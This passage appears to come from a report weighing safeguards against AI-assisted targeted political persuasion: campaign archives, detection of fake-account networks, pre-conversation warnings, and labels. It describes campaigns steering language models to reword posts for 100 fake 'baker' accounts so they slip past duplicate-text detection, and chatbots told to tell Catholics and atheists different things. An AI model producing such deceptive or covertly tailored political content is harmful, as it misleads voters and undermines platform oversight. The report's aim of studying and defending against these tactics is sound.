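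Outside researchers have used detailed records to work out which audiences each Swiss party reached (Capozzi) and to catch a Hungarian page rerunning the same few videos (Voltsichina and colleagues). This is decent evidence that records help people investigate campaigns, but not that they make campaigns behave better.

A campaign that pays people to write might produce five versions of a leaflet, few enough for a journalist to read, but a campaign with a steered model might produce 500. An archive of that size would need a way to group near copies and point out real differences, for example if one version promises a free bus and another promises that fares will cover the cost. Language models could do much of this sorting.

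Chatbot conversations are harder to archive because each one is different and many contain private facts. A campaign could instead publish the instructions and approved material it gives the chatbot. This would reveal an instruction to tell Catholics one thing and atheists another, but not everything the chatbot says.

Archives do relatively little harm to honest campaigns, although rivals learn something about their strategy. Very precise audience descriptions might also expose members of small groups. The bigger weakness is that archives would not include unpaid posts, such as those of the 100 fake bakers.

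### Finding coordinated accounts

Platforms have to find the fake accounts that pose as bakers. This matters more than most safeguards because cheap writing helps a campaign most when exposure is free.

There is good evidence that people can find such networks, and some evidence that they find them late. Linvill and Warren, for example, exposed the network of fake American conservatives about six months after it began. Nobody can tell how typical that delay is, because the networks that remain hidden can't be counted.

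A simple way to find fake accounts is to look for many copies of the same text. Using a language model to word each post differently defeats this method, and steering might make the posts sound more like the group. These techniques do less to hide other signs, such as accounts that appear on the same day, reply to the same people and go quiet at the same hours. The model's developer may also see that one customer is writing for all 100 accounts, which the platform can't see. Anthropic reports sharing intelligence with authorities and other companies, and such cooperation could catch networks that neither the developer nor the platform would notice alone.

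Real people coordinate too. If the bakers' association asks its members to post about the bus on Monday morning, their posts may look a lot like a fake network's. A platform that removes accounts too eagerly would silence small groups that have few other ways to be heard, so it should look for evidence that the people are invented, not just that they agree.

### A warning before the conversation

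Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a safeguard aimed at the audience. Before a conversation, they told some people that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted "to persuade or manipulate", and may emphasize one side of an issue.

In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political issues with Grok 4.5. The model argued against each person's initial position, or for a randomly chosen side if the person was near the middle. People rated their views from 0 to 100 before and after, and those in the housing experiment also said which of two organizations should get a $100 donation.

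| Experiment | Warning | Change in persuasion (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | General | −1.81 | −2.89 to −0.74 |
| 15 issues | General | −3.23 | −6.51 to 0.04 |
| 15 issues | General, plus the side the model would argue | −3.50 | −6.93 to −0.06 |

Orchinik and Rand combined the results and estimated that the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48.1%, with an interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. They calculated a percentage for each issue and then averaged them. When they averaged in points instead, the reduction was 2.06 points. People who got no warning moved by 8.42 points on average, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter. However, the 8.42 is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.50 to 16.34, and the averages give different weights to different issues. "Roughly half" is a fair summary of the published analysis, but a platform that adopted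 the warning could well see a smaller reduction.

Even 2 points is nearly five times the 0.43 points that personal information added in the British experiments, so a warning might more than cancel the benefit of tailoring without anyone having to detect or ban tailoring. This is a guess about how the two effects would combine, because nobody in these experiments talked to a model steered toward their group.

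Telling people which side the model would argue made no significant difference. This is convenient because a phone company, a school or an election office could give a general warning without knowing who is behind a chatbot.

The warning didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general, which fell by 0.83 points out of 100 (interval −2.35 to 0.69). But the experiments didn't test whether the warning made people less willing to believe accurate information. A warned voter might resist a misleading claim about a candidate but also ignore a correct one about where to vote. Orchinik and Rand say future work should look for warnings that make people more discerning, not just more skeptical.

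Warnings may also work less well outside the study. The researchers measured people's views right after the conversation, when people had just read the warning. Someone who saw the same notice every day might stop reading it within a week. A company with a popular chatbot could add a warning, but someone running a campaign through fake accounts would have little reason to.

### What labels are good for

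Labeling a message as AI-generated doesn't seem to protect people from being persuaded by it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) found that a policy message changed people's views about as much whether or not they knew an AI had written it. This fits what Chen and colleagues found with chatbots that posed as a teacher.

The difference may be that people learn from a label what wrote the message, while a warning alerts them to a possible motive behind it. An argument for the bus is no worse because a machine wrote it, but it deserves a second look if somebody set up the machine to leave out the cost. These studies also used different formats and issues, so the explanation needs a direct test.

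Announcing that a message is tailored can even help the campaign, as it did with Metson's emails, so a party might willingly tell bakers that it wrote a message for them.

Labels still matter for accountability. If a message is labeled with its sponsor and the fact that a chatbot wrote it, a voter knows whom to complain to when it is wrong, and a journalist can match it with other messages from the same source. A platform can also remove a message because its label is false or missing, without having to judge whether the argument is manipulative. Labels serve these purposes only if they identify the sponsor, since "Made with AI" alone doesn't show who is responsible.

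Campaigns that label their messages honestly lose little beyond some goodwill, and dishonest campaigns can leave the labels off. Technical marks don't solve this problem for text. OpenAI is adding invisible watermarks to the images its products generate, but the wording of a leaflet carries no such mark, and the owner of an open-weight model could switch one off.

### Ranking the safeguards

This ranking reflects the evidence that each safeguard reduces harm from targeted persuasion, not how easily anyone could adopt it:

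1. **Warnings before AI conversations.** Two randomized experiments found less persuasion, though only in the short term.
2. **Developers' enforcement against deception.** Companies have disrupted real operations and published test results, but mostly assess themselves.
3. **Detection of coordinated accounts.** Investigators have exposed real networks, with no measure of how many they miss.
4. **Archives of every version.** Detailed records have helped researchers, but their effect on campaigns is unknown.
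5. **Persuasion and accuracy tests for each group.** The methods work, but they reduce harm only if someone acts on the results.
6. **Staged release of steering tools.** The case rests on argument, and it is weak for tools built from published polls.
7. **AI labels.** Experiments have tested them directly and found no protection against persuasion, so the case for them is accountability.
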